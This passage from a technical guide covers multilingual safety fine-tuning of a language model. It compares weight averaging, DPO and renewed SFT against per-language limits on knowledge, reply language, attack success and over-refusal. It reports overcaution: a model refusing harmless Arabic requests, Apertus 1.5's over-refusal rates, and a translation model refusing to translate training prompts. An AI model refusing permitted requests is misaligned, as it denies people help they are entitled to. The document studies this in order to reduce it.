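In the other four languages, the model lost at most 2 points of knowledge and became safer. The 12-point losses in Thai and Swahili are well outside the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points if, in each language, 150 answers changed from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

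The Thai and Swahili losses have different causes. When the developer puts five worked examples before each question, the Thai score rises to 54, but the Swahili score reaches only 33. The same examples barely change the original model's scores. Many of the failed Thai replies contain the right answer in English, which the scoring program didn't recognise. Most of the model's Thai knowledge is therefore probably intact. The developer then finds that a third of the Thai training prompts had English answers, because the translation model had refused to translate them.

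The model answers Swahili questions in Swahili but chooses the wrong options, and it has become worse at predicting ordinary Swahili text. Its training mix contained no general Swahili instructions, only Swahili safety examples. It has probably lost some real skill in Swahili.

In Arabic, the mix had 900 refusals but only 40 harmless counterexamples, compared with about 600 in each of the other languages. A native speaker reads 50 of the 135 refused harmless requests and thinks the model was right to refuse 8 of them. The true over-refusal rate is therefore nearer 23% than 27%, which is still far too high.

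### Setting limits and comparing candidates

Before trying any remedy, the developer sets limits for every language. Knowledge scores may fall at most 3 points below the original, which is slightly more than the margin of error. The minimum scores are 67 in English, 54 in Arabic, 53 in Thai and 41 in Swahili, and the other four languages follow the same rule. At least 95% of replies must be in the right language, attack success must be at most 5%, and over-refusal must be at most 10%.

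The developer first averages the weights from before and after safety SFT, because both checkpoints are available and averaging needs no training. Keeping half of the safety change restores much of the lost skill but lets too many attacks through. Keeping more restores too little skill, and keeping less makes the model even less safe.

The developer then runs a short round of DPO on the averaged model's own answers. For harmless Arabic requests, the developer prefers a helpful answer over a refusal, and for Thai requests, a Thai answer over an English one. For harmful requests in all eight languages, the preferred answer is a refusal, so that the model doesn't simply learn to comply more often.

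The most expensive candidate repeats SFT from the original checkpoint. The developer replaces the English answers to Thai prompts, adds general Swahili instructions and Arabic counterexamples, lowers the learning rate and replays some Swahili text. The same kind of DPO follows. These are the scores that decide between the candidates:

| Candidate | Thai knowledge | Swahili knowledge | Thai replies in Thai | Arabic over-refusal | Swahili attack success |
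|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | At least 53 | At least 41 | At least 95 | At most 10 | At most 5 |
| Safety SFT | 44 | 32 | 68 | 27 | 6 |
| Average | 52 | 40 | 93 | 14 | 13 |
| Average, then DPO | 54 | 39 | 97 | 7 | 4 |
| New SFT, then DPO | 55 | 42 | 98 | 8 | 4 |

The averaged model with DPO misses only the Swahili knowledge floor. It scores 5 points below its original score there, so the loss is probably real, which is a reason not to lower the floor by 2 points. The new SFT run is the only candidate that meets every limit, including those for the languages not shown.

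Even so, the developer shouldn't release it yet. An attack success rate of 4% on 500 prompts has a margin of error of 1.7 points, so the true rate in Swahili could be above the limit. The developer also chose this candidate partly for its good scores on these prompts. To check, the developer has native speakers write 2,000 new harmful requests, and 72 of them succeed. That is a rate of 3.6%, which is below the 5% limit even after adding the margin of error of about 0.8 points.

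Projects built with Tiny Aya found that safety behaviour "shifts dramatically" when a prompt mixes languages, according to Cohere (2026). The developer therefore also tests harmful and harmless requests that combine English with each of the other languages. If those results also stay within the limits, the model is ready for release.

If Swahili had failed, a company that runs the model on its own servers could have sent Swahili requests to a different model. A developer who publishes the weights can't do this, because anyone can still use the model in Swahili. The developer would have had to repair the model or delay the release.

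### Starting from someone else's aligned model

Many developers start with only an aligned checkpoint, without its training data or the pretrained model behind it. They can't measure how much the original alignment reduced multilingual skill, but they can use the checkpoint as the baseline for their own changes. They should keep an untouched copy, which they can later average with the new model, use as the frozen reference in DPO, or use to generate harmless text for replay. If the checkpoint is weak in Swahili, averaging with it or replaying its text won't supply the missing skill.

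In that case the developer needs Swahili data or another model that performs well in Swahili. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) presents merging as a less resource-intensive option for languages that lack instruction data, provided a compatible model exists.

Neuwinger and colleagues' work on Apertus 1.5 shows the risk of retraining an aligned model on a new mix. They started from the instruction-tuned version and ran SFT, then DPO:

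| Stage | Attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 2.3 | 23.2 | 70.2 | 80.2 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 13.5 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| After SFT and DPO | 1.3 | 6.0 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

The two stages cut over-refusal by almost three-quarters without making the model less safe, but SFT lowered scores on each English skill test by about 7 points, and DPO barely changed them. A developer whose only problem is over-refusal could therefore try DPO on the released model's own answers first, and use SFT only if DPO can't bring over-refusal below the limit. This table doesn't test DPO alone, so the resulting model would need the same checks in every language.
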